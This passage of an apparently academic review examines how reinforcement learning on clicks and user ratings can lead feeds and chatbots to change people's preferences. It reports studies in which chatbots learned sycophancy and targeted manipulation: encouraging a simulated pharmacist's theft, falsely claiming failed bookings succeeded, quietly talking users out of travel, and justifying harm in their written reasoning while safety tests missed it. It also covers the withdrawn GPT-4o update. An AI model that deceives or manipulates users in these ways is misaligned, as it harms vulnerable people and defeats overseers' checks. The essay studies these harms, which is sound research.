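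The evidence on habits is stronger. In the "Digital Addiction" experiment, people who were paid to use social media less were still using it less several weeks after the payments stopped. The rise in night-time use after the sleep reminders also lasted for weeks, though the software's learning may have caused much of it. Both results suggest that a few weeks can change how much people use a service, but neither shows that people came to value different things.

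None of these trials separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of ordinary ranking. Liu and colleagues used a fixed rule, and Piccardi and colleagues reordered posts by scores from a language model. The experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram compared a company's entire ranking system with a chronological feed. Luo and colleagues describe a system that ranks videos by predicted viewing, likes and shares, and keeps learning from the results. Kuaishou compared its OneRec model with and without reinforcement learning, but measured viewing and time spent, not what people wanted afterwards.

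The experiments therefore can't show whether a system that plans ahead changes people more than one that doesn't, but they suggest that a system can have a lasting effect without planning. On X, the influence lasted through the accounts people followed. On the Chinese service, software that kept learning was probably enough to make the effect last.

### Small effects or short trials

The simplest interpretation of the political experiments is that feeds have small effects and fear of them is exaggerated. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful radicalizing instruments. If recommendations had changed most people quickly and strongly, these trials should have detected it. They were large, the researchers set out their plans in advance, and several of the null results are precise. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for stronger effects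 among people with extreme views, weak digital skills or feeds full of like-minded content, and found no significant differences.

The other interpretation is that the trials were too short, and their participants' views too settled, for important changes to appear. The average participant in the X experiment was about 50 and had had decades to form opinions about immigration and crime, while a 14-year-old is still working out what to care about. All these experiments studied adults except the Chinese one, which did not measure attitudes.

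An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed changed 2% of its users dramatically, by 2 SD, and left everyone else alone, the average would move by only 0.04 SD. The Facebook experiment could not have ruled that out. Slow change is hard to detect too. A drift of 0.005 SD a week would add up to only about 0.07 SD in three months, but 1.3 SD in five years.

But we have no good reason to assume that a small effect keeps growing at the same rate. The increase in total app use after the sleep reminders shrank and then disappeared, and the anger in the hostile-posts experiment seems to have faded within days. People also get bored, argue with friends and change jobs, any of which could offset a feed's effect. If we treat every null result as proof that the trial was too short, no trial could count against the claim that feeds change people.

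Trials that assign individuals at random also miss effects that reach both groups. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because an algorithm rewards them, people with chronological feeds will see angrier posts too, and comparing the groups will not reveal the change. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta experiments, which could not measure how ranking affects what people write.

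On balance, the experiments are strong evidence against the idea that feeds rapidly transform most adults' politics. They do show that a feed can shift people's views of current events and their feelings about political opponents by small but measurable amounts. They provide very little evidence about how years of personalization affect the tastes of someone who started using feeds at 13, because researchers have mostly not measured this.

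### What a decisive study would need

A better study would begin when people join a service, since turning an algorithm on may have effects that turning it off doesn't reverse. It would randomly assign them to a chronological feed, a feed that predicts the next response, or an RL feed with a long horizon. The two personalized feeds would need the same reward and the same supply of items, so that any difference between them came from planning ahead. Each would also have to learn only from its own group's data.

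The study would have to run for at least a year and measure preferences outside the feed. About once a month, researchers could show all participants the same selection of items in random order, record what they chose, and ask what they wanted to spend more or less time on. They could also keep a frozen copy of the original software and run it on each person's current data. If the live feed had changed but the frozen copy would recommend much the same things as before, the software's learning would be the more likely cause. If people made different choices from the shared selection, their preferences had changed. After the trial, everyone would spend several months on the same feed so researchers could see which differences lasted.

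Finding enough participants is a problem mainly for the surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02 SD between two groups, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each. A large service has that many users in a single city, but persuading them to answer questions for a year would be expensive. Detecting effects on a small minority would require even larger groups, or recruiting people the researchers had reason to think were vulnerable. To capture changes in what people post, researchers would have to assign whole regions or communities, rather than individuals, to different feeds.

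Even clear evidence that a feed changed people's preferences would not settle whether it reduced their autonomy, because people can be glad to have changed. Researchers should ask participants at the start of an experiment what kinds of change they would welcome, before the feed can influence their answers. At the end, they could show the same participants what the feed recommended and how their choices developed, and ask whether they accept that history.

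## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A feed can only select from existing items, while a chatbot writes each reply for one reader. Suppose a man wants to hear that he is right to stop speaking to his brother. A feed may have nothing on the subject, but a chatbot can make the case in seconds, using the brother's name and the details of their quarrel.

The man also reveals far more to a chatbot than to a feed. Feed software has to infer people's moods and motives from clicks and scrolling, but in conversation people explain their reasons and often mention their debts, their fears and who has let them down. A chatbot could use this information to advise them well or to exploit them, depending partly on what its training rewards.

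### How ratings become rewards

The large language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage of ChatGPT's training, which uses RL. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. In RL terms, the conversation so far is the state, the response is the action, and the model is the policy.

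Developers have often taken these scores from paid annotators, who compare different answers to the same question. Users' ratings are free and arrive constantly, but a user normally sees only one answer and gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can learn from these single ratings by training a reward model to predict how likely a response is to get a thumbs-up, or by using an algorithm that learns directly from separate sets of liked and disliked responses. They then release the new version, collect ratings of its responses and repeat the process.

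A thumbs-up records what someone thought of a response soon after reading it. A traveller may give one to a message confirming a flight, then discover at the airport that the chatbot never booked it. Paid annotators make the same kind of mistake, but a chatbot usually has no information about them, so training can only find tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation before they rate a response, which lets training find tricks that work on a particular kind of person.

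The most familiar way a chatbot can gain users' approval is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If users like responses that agree with them, training on their ratings will encourage sycophancy.

### What a chatbot learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and trained it on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, in 28 sub-environments grouped into four settings:

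| Setting | Sub-environments | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | 12 | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 4 | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | 8 | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
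| Politics | 4 | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The conversations lasted one or two turns, and the simulated user scored each reply from 1 to 10. Out of every 160 conversations, the researchers counted the ten with the highest scores as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that needs only examples labeled good or bad. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the scores stopped rising.

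The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, although nobody had instructed it to lie or encourage bad habits. Its first answers were almost all harmless, and it could find higher-scoring ones only through random variation in what it wrote. The harmful behaviour grew more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described it as borrowing, and advised her on keeping the inventory straight so that nobody would notice.

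In this first round of experiments, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Many real people seeking therapy would prefer a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

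Even a small share of susceptible users can affect how a chatbot learns to behave. Suppose these users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating is 7.94 when everyone gets honest advice and 2.14 when everyone gets encouragement. It rises to 8.02 when only the susceptible users get encouragement and the rest get honest advice. Training to maximize the average rating therefore favors targeting susceptible users, even though the gain over honest advice for everyone is only 0.08 points.

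The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even faster in another test, where the notes didn't call anyone gullible and differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest. Training can still reward a chatbot that makes such mistakes. Under the scoring above, encouragement scores higher on average whenever the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 60%, so up to four in ten of the people it encourages might not be susceptible.

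### Safeguards that missed the problem

Standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect what the chatbot had learned. Its scores frequently stayed about the same as the original model's, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. A general test is unlikely to include someone who resembles the targeted users and asks for permission to gamble.

Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the test scores, so a developer relying on them might have thought the problem was solved.

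The researchers had more success when they used another model to remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This often reduced harm, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is arguably worse for autonomy than the lie, because a traveller eventually finds out about a missing ticket, while someone persuaded to stay at home may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

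Reading a model's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers asked the trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, the models almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user. This text may not reflect what produced the reply, but a developer who searched it for ill intent would mostly find expressions of concern for the user.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting the simulated users had good experiences after taking the harmful action, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The models were small by current standards, though the researchers found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the first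 model had.

The training horizon was also only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour much. The chatbot therefore mostly exploited weaknesses its users already had, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a longer horizon would lead it to change what people want, as the theory of influence incentives predicts. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues published at about the same time. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions.

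### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened six months later in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

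The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. The two replies score equally when approval counts for about 29%, so a moderate change in the weights can reverse which reply training favours, even if each signal looks sensible by itself.

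Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to win approval will tend to score well on them.

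This is the clearest public case of user ratings contributing to sycophancy in a major product. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI did not publish figures that separate the effects, so the effect of the ratings alone is unclear. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should penalize advice people come to regret, but as with feeds, a long-term measure can also reward dependence.

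### Chai Research and the returning user

OpenAI at least meant its main reward signal to limit how much its model sought users' approval. Chai Research, which is unrelated to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, set out to make its chatbots as engaging as possible. People use its app to talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how the company used users' behaviour instead of ratings. The engineers trained a reward model on past conversations to predict how a user would react to a reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score. This was not yet RL, because selecting a reply did not change the chatbot itself, but the engineers described it as a first step towards RL.

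They compared three versions of the reward model with a chatbot that had none, assigning new users to each for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that best prolonged a conversation differed from those that best brought people back, which fits the model of a user with two selves. But people may return to a simulated friend because they are lonely or have stopped calling their real friends, as well as because they enjoy it.

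Reward models based on star ratings increased engagement less than those based on users' behaviour. One that predicted whether a reply would get the top rating had almost no effect on conversation length, perhaps because 84% of rated replies already got that rating. In other tests, reward models that predicted behaviour lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

Each reply's score reflected only the next message or two, but the engineers judged their most promising reward models by 30-day retention. In a later press release, *The Research Lab Has Now Trained A Social LLM* (2025), CHAI lists the RL algorithm GRPO among the techniques it credits with more engaging conversations and better 30-day retention. CHAI also reports that its users spend 196% more time in its mobile app than ChatGPT's users spend in theirs. This is a poor comparison of the training methods, since people use CHAI mainly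 for entertainment and often use ChatGPT for quick answers.

Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimize for user feedback. In one, a widow blamed her husband's suicide on his conversations with a Chai chatbot. The researchers think the published screenshots resemble the text their own models learned to write. The resemblance is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish the cause. Companion apps also attract people who are already isolated, and nobody outside the company can tell from screenshots whether a differently trained chatbot would have replied better.

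### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Individual cases can't show how common such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns. More than 95% of the classifications fell within one severity level of a human rater's.

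The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could give the user false beliefs. It has value judgement distortion potential if the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, and action distortion potential if the user hands over decisions that depend on their values.

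Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis.

The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly asks about their marriage.

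The chatbot seldom invented facts. More often, it endorsed what the user already believed, such as that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. In other conversations, it called the user's partner toxic or wrote complete romantic messages for the user to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent these messages and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

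A conversation with the potential to reduce a user's autonomy isn't necessarily harmful, since patients also leave some decisions to their doctors. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had done something they regretted. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

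Sharma and colleagues studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase. New Claude models came out at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase took months. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Alternatively, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

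Conversations with each kind of distortion potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted or made moral judgements against their own values, which they often regretted. Training on these ratings can therefore discourage harms that users notice in time, but it may reward harms they don't notice.

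### Controlled studies of sycophancy

The Claude study could not show what the same people would have thought after a different conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this by randomly assigning people to chatbots. They first measured how sycophantic 11 widely used models were. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of cases.

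In the first of two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read about a dispute and then an AI response that either supported the person in the wrong or didn't. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to endorse users' actions either about as often as commercial models do or less often.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the first experiment, about 2 points and 1.5 points, perhaps because readers know less about a stranger's quarrel than about their own and are easier to sway. The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may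 partly explain the effects.

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so it was not limited to an especially gullible minority. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found across three experiments with 2,405 people in total that even one conversation could reduce willingness to take responsibility.

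Both 2025 experiments compared one chatbot with another rather than with no chatbot, so part of the gap may have arisen because the less agreeable chatbot persuaded people that they were wrong. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, and someone who feels vindicated at first may still apologize later. "Dependence" here means wanting to use the chatbot again, which is much weaker than being unable to manage without it.

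*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice, and 439 completed the second survey. Those who had used a chatbot more intensively at the start later reported using it more for companionship and telling it more about themselves. Sustained companionship use also predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But the study didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so people whose friendships were already fading may simply have talked to chatbots more.

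Users might mark down manipulative responses if they could easily recognize them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral chatbot response. The study counted deceptive or manipulative steering whether or not anyone had designed it, which avoids the dispute over whether manipulation requires intention. Participants readily noticed when a chatbot posed as an authority or asked intrusive questions, but they often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. A few preferred the manipulative response even after recognizing it because it was comforting or convenient.

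A company that trains a chatbot to be kinder might unintentionally make it more sycophantic, even without using customer ratings. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models became more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability.

### When people ask for agreement

People often want validation and ask for it directly. In the Claude conversations, most users whose beliefs were at risk of distortion sought confirmation or built on what the chatbot had already endorsed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a real and lasting wish to defer to someone else. A woman who has thought hard about leaving an abusive partner may ask for encouragement because she knows she tends to lose her nerve. If the chatbot insisted on presenting his side, it would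 work against a decision she had made for herself.

A chatbot is also sometimes right to agree. The man who wants to cut off his brother may have put up with years of cruelty, and a forum of strangers could easily misjudge him. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human comparison answers probably reflect American norms. But a chatbot trained for approval would probably agree just as warmly if the brother had only forgotten a birthday, so its agreement gives the man little help in judging which situation he is in.

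Tailored help can widen a person's options too. Someone who does not understand their tenancy agreement can ask a chatbot to explain it at their level, and then challenge a landlord they would otherwise have obeyed. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on averaged preferences imposes more on users than personalization does. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a single model will learn to be direct with everyone. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. A chatbot that treats everyone alike may therefore also influence what people think, or at least what they are willing to write.

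This is a good argument for adapting to users but a weaker one for rewarding their approval. A chatbot needs information about a user to match their vocabulary, and also to find the flattery that works on them. Gârbacea would let chatbots adapt their style freely, require safeguards on topics that involve people's values, and keep factual accuracy the same for everyone. Gârbacea also concedes that satisfying people's present preferences too well may remove the friction that leads them to reconsider those preferences.

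The observational evidence doesn't establish that RL is the cause. Models may learn to flatter before any RL, because they first learn from human writing, in which people often flatter each other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of today's sycophancy comes from RL. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation between user ratings and risky conversations, but they did not compare versions of Claude trained with and without those ratings, so their data don't show the effect of training on them.

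The researchers also tested whether selecting responses for a reward model's approval makes disempowering responses more common. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 responses to each, and picked the one that scored highest with a preference model, the kind of reward model that developers use in training. This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for its approval neither clearly raised nor clearly lowered the rate of disempowering responses. A carefully built reward therefore need not push a chatbot towards taking over people's decisions, though this one did not clearly discourage it either.

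The case against training on approval is strongest where the reward is raw user feedback with few other constraints, as in the simulations and, to a lesser extent, the withdrawn GPT-4o update. It is weaker for chatbots in general because most companies do not publish how heavily they weight user ratings. A developer could measure the effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether user ratings count towards the reward, then randomly assigning consenting users to one or the other. Asking those users a month later which conversations they were glad to have had would be more informative than ratings given at the time.

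## Choosing an objective when preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to follow one instruction and ignore the other.

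There is good reason to follow the first instruction, because Alice gave it to overrule the second. It would be useless if it lapsed as soon as she was hungry. But she may have recovered since then, or decided after months that the diet isn't worth it. An assistant that kept refusing would then be holding her to a plan she has dropped. The second instruction is more recent, and she is the one who will eat the meal, but it may also be the lapse she foresaw.

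Making Alice wait a day would help distinguish a craving from a change of mind, but it wouldn't help if the assistant had caused the change. In another version of the story, developers train the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content about it, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help. She would still say she was content after any waiting period.

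### Earlier and later selves

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form when they unintentionally adjust their wants to what they can get, like the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A system can therefore make people content by taking options away. If a job site never shows a woman engineering jobs, she may stop looking for them, and her contentment is then poor evidence that the site serves her well. But adapting can also be sensible, as when an injured runner comes to love swimming, so it takes judgement to decide whether a preference's history counts against it.

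Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) considers someone who wanted above all to be a poet when young and has since lost the desire. Some desires are meant to apply only while the person still has them. A child who wants a magician at next year's birthday party presumably wants one only if the idea still appeals by then. The young poet's desire had no such condition, and Alice likewise meant her first instruction to apply even after she stopped agreeing with it. But few people think a man of fifty has to write poems because he longed to at fifteen, so meaning a wish to last doesn't make it binding forever.

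Parfit also examined the view that people should act on their present aims, without giving special weight to the aims they will have later. This view offers little protection against an influencer, who can change someone's aims and then act on the new ones, since those are now the person's present aims.

Some choices, such as becoming a parent, change what the chooser values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by predicting how much they will value the result. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why these changes in values are a problem for Thaler and Sunstein's test, under which a nudge is legitimate if people would judge afterwards, with full information and clear heads, that it left them better off. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to stay childless into adopting.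 He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, even though it changed the values he uses to judge it.

Pettigrew adapts a harsher case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child and be glad she went ahead, because waiting would have produced a different child, but the prospect of being glad later is a bad reason not to wait.

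Pettigrew argues that asking people both before and after the nudge also fails to solve the problem. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's own test still requires approval at both times, but each judgement must also give some weight to what the person values at other times. The test draws on Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which proposes that people whose values may change should choose using a weighted average of the values of their different selves.

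Suppose a childless woman rates staying childless at 10, now and later, and rates being a parent at 6. If she became a parent, she would rate being a parent at 20. If her present and future ratings count equally, parenthood scores 13 and staying childless scores 10. If her present ratings count for 80%, parenthood scores 8.8 and staying childless still scores 10. Parenthood scores higher only when the weight on her present ratings is below about 71%, and it isn't obvious how anyone should choose that weight.

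A system that could shape her later self would have another way to change the result. If it could make her value parenthood at 100, parenthood would win unless her present values received more than about 96% of the weight. Pettigrew's 2019 theory was meant for people deciding about their own lives. If a company's software used it without further limits, the software would be rewarded for creating whichever future self would be most enthusiastic.

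### Eight possible objectives

Software needs a definite formula, so Carroll and colleagues compared eight, using their model of a user whose scores can change.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | The system gains by turning the user into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The user at the end | The only judge is the person the system has produced |
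| Initial reward | The user at the start | Early wishes become fixed, and the later user may be miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the system | The system can't help the user improve on that development, and may still push them elsewhere |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | The system may have to do nothing, and it can't cause welcome changes |
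| Myopic reward | The user now, for the next step only | Clickbait can still win, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still push the user away from that version |
| Unanimous improvement (the paper's "ParetoUD") | Every version of the user that the system could bring about | One objection can block a plan |

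Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. An RL feed trained on clicks roughly maximizes real-time reward. A chatbot trained on ratings comes close to maximizing final reward if we treat each reply as a small attempt at influence, because people rate a reply after reading it. Learning someone's preferences only once and then optimizing for them over a long period resembles maximizing initial reward. A therapy chatbot built that way could keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking after the patient had begun to doubt them.

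The paper's poet example, adapted from Parfit, shows why honouring the initial preference can go badly. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he discovers he hates being a poet. In the paper, each step he spends as an unhappy poet scores −10. Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each step of poetry at 10 and each step of anything else at 0, and the assistant works with him for 20 steps.

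The ambitious Derek scores a life of poetry at 200 and being left alone at 0. An assistant that maximizes initial reward will therefore make him a poet and keep him writing poetry. If Derek instead scores each step as he lives through it, the first step scores 10 and the other 19 score −10 each, for a total of −180. The assistant has done exactly what he initially wanted, but he is unhappy for 19 of the 20 steps.

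Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone. Under final reward, the assistant keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He gives it up, recovers his ambition and looks back on his career with approval.

A system that maximizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because his misery would lower the total. But with the same objective, the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. No formula that depends only on the numbers can be right about every case. Bob's example has the same numbers as that of Diana, the tired woman whose fitness app could nudge her to work out, so the formula has to recommend the same thing for both. Anyone who thinks the app should nudge Diana and the feed should leave Bob alone is relying on something other than the numbers, such as what conspiracy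 theories and exercise do to people.

### Giving every self a veto

Unanimous improvement is the most cautious of the eight objectives. A plan passes if every version of the user that the system could bring about would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks a passing plan that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

This objective sometimes allows useful action. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would rather be a cook and the future teacher would rather be a teacher, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. The objective provides no basis for choosing between them, even though the assistant's choice determines which future Taylor will exist.

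In the examples of Bob, Diana and Derek, this objective allows only inaction. Diana would reject the nudge to exercise when tired, which rules it out however much she would welcome it when energetic. Inaction always passes because it is the baseline against which every version of the user judges a plan. Each additional version can make other plans less likely to pass, since any version can block them. If there were 20 versions and each had an independent 90% chance of approving a plan, the plan would pass only about 12% of the time.

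The more a system can change people, the fewer actions this objective is likely to permit. That restriction is reasonable for a system nobody needs, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers who find no acceptable action should ask whether to build the system at all. But it is a poor rule for a language tutor or a therapist, because people go to them in order to change.

Agreement between selves doesn't guarantee that the influence is acceptable either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks less water than he would like. The system can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration, and unanimous improvement favours a moderate amount of this. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. The objective requires that each self prefer the outcome to inaction, but it doesn't assess the method, and frightening people for their own good is questionable.

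### Removing the incentive to change tastes

Some researchers have tried to stop software from being rewarded for changing people's preferences, so that nobody has to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences are the right ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the software credit for only some of the ways in which an action can lead to reward. Engineers choose a default action and estimate how the user's preferences would develop after it. They then score every other action as if preferences had developed that way.

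Suppose a feed can start with a comedy clip, which gets 20 clicks per hundred users, or a gambling clip, which gets 10. Later videos will get 100 clicks if users' tastes stay the same and 150 if users become interested in gambling, which happens only if they see the gambling clip. An ordinary long-horizon objective scores the comedy clip at 20 + 100 = 120 and the gambling clip at 10 + 150 = 160. The path-specific objective leaves out the 50 clicks that come from the change in tastes, so the gambling clip scores 110, below the comedy clip's 120.

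The method removes the reward for changing users' tastes, but it doesn't prevent their tastes from changing. If the gambling clip got 25 clicks immediately, it would score 125, the feed would show it, and users would still become interested in gambling.

One of the paper's simulations shows that an agent using this method can still benefit from a harm it had no incentive to cause. A software agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because each action is scored as if the person had stayed put. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path too. Similarly, a feed with this objective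 would have no incentive to make a user lonely, but it could still take advantage of a user who was already lonely.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news feed from Krueger and colleagues' work, in which users always become more interested in whatever they see. They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would otherwise have developed. One simulated a feed of random articles, another assumed that each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the third assumed that preferences stayed as they were at the start. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

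None of them stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where preferences are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because many sources already influence people. Stability is less plausible for a 13-year-old's interests or a gambler's habits.

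Engineers can calculate the scores in a simulation, where they can hold preferences fixed and change everything else. But experiments on real people can't generally establish these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, because nobody can show someone a month of videos while keeping their tastes as they would have been without the videos.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) considers the more direct goal of keeping tastes close to where they started. In its model, a user's taste moves towards recommended items they like and away from those they dislike. Suppose a user's liking for jazz is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each recommendation has a modest effect (a step size of 0.1). By the model's equations, liking rises to about 0.83 after ten jazz recommendations and 0.97 after twenty. Satisfying users is therefore almost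 trivial in this model, because the software can find anything they slightly like and keep recommending it until they love it.

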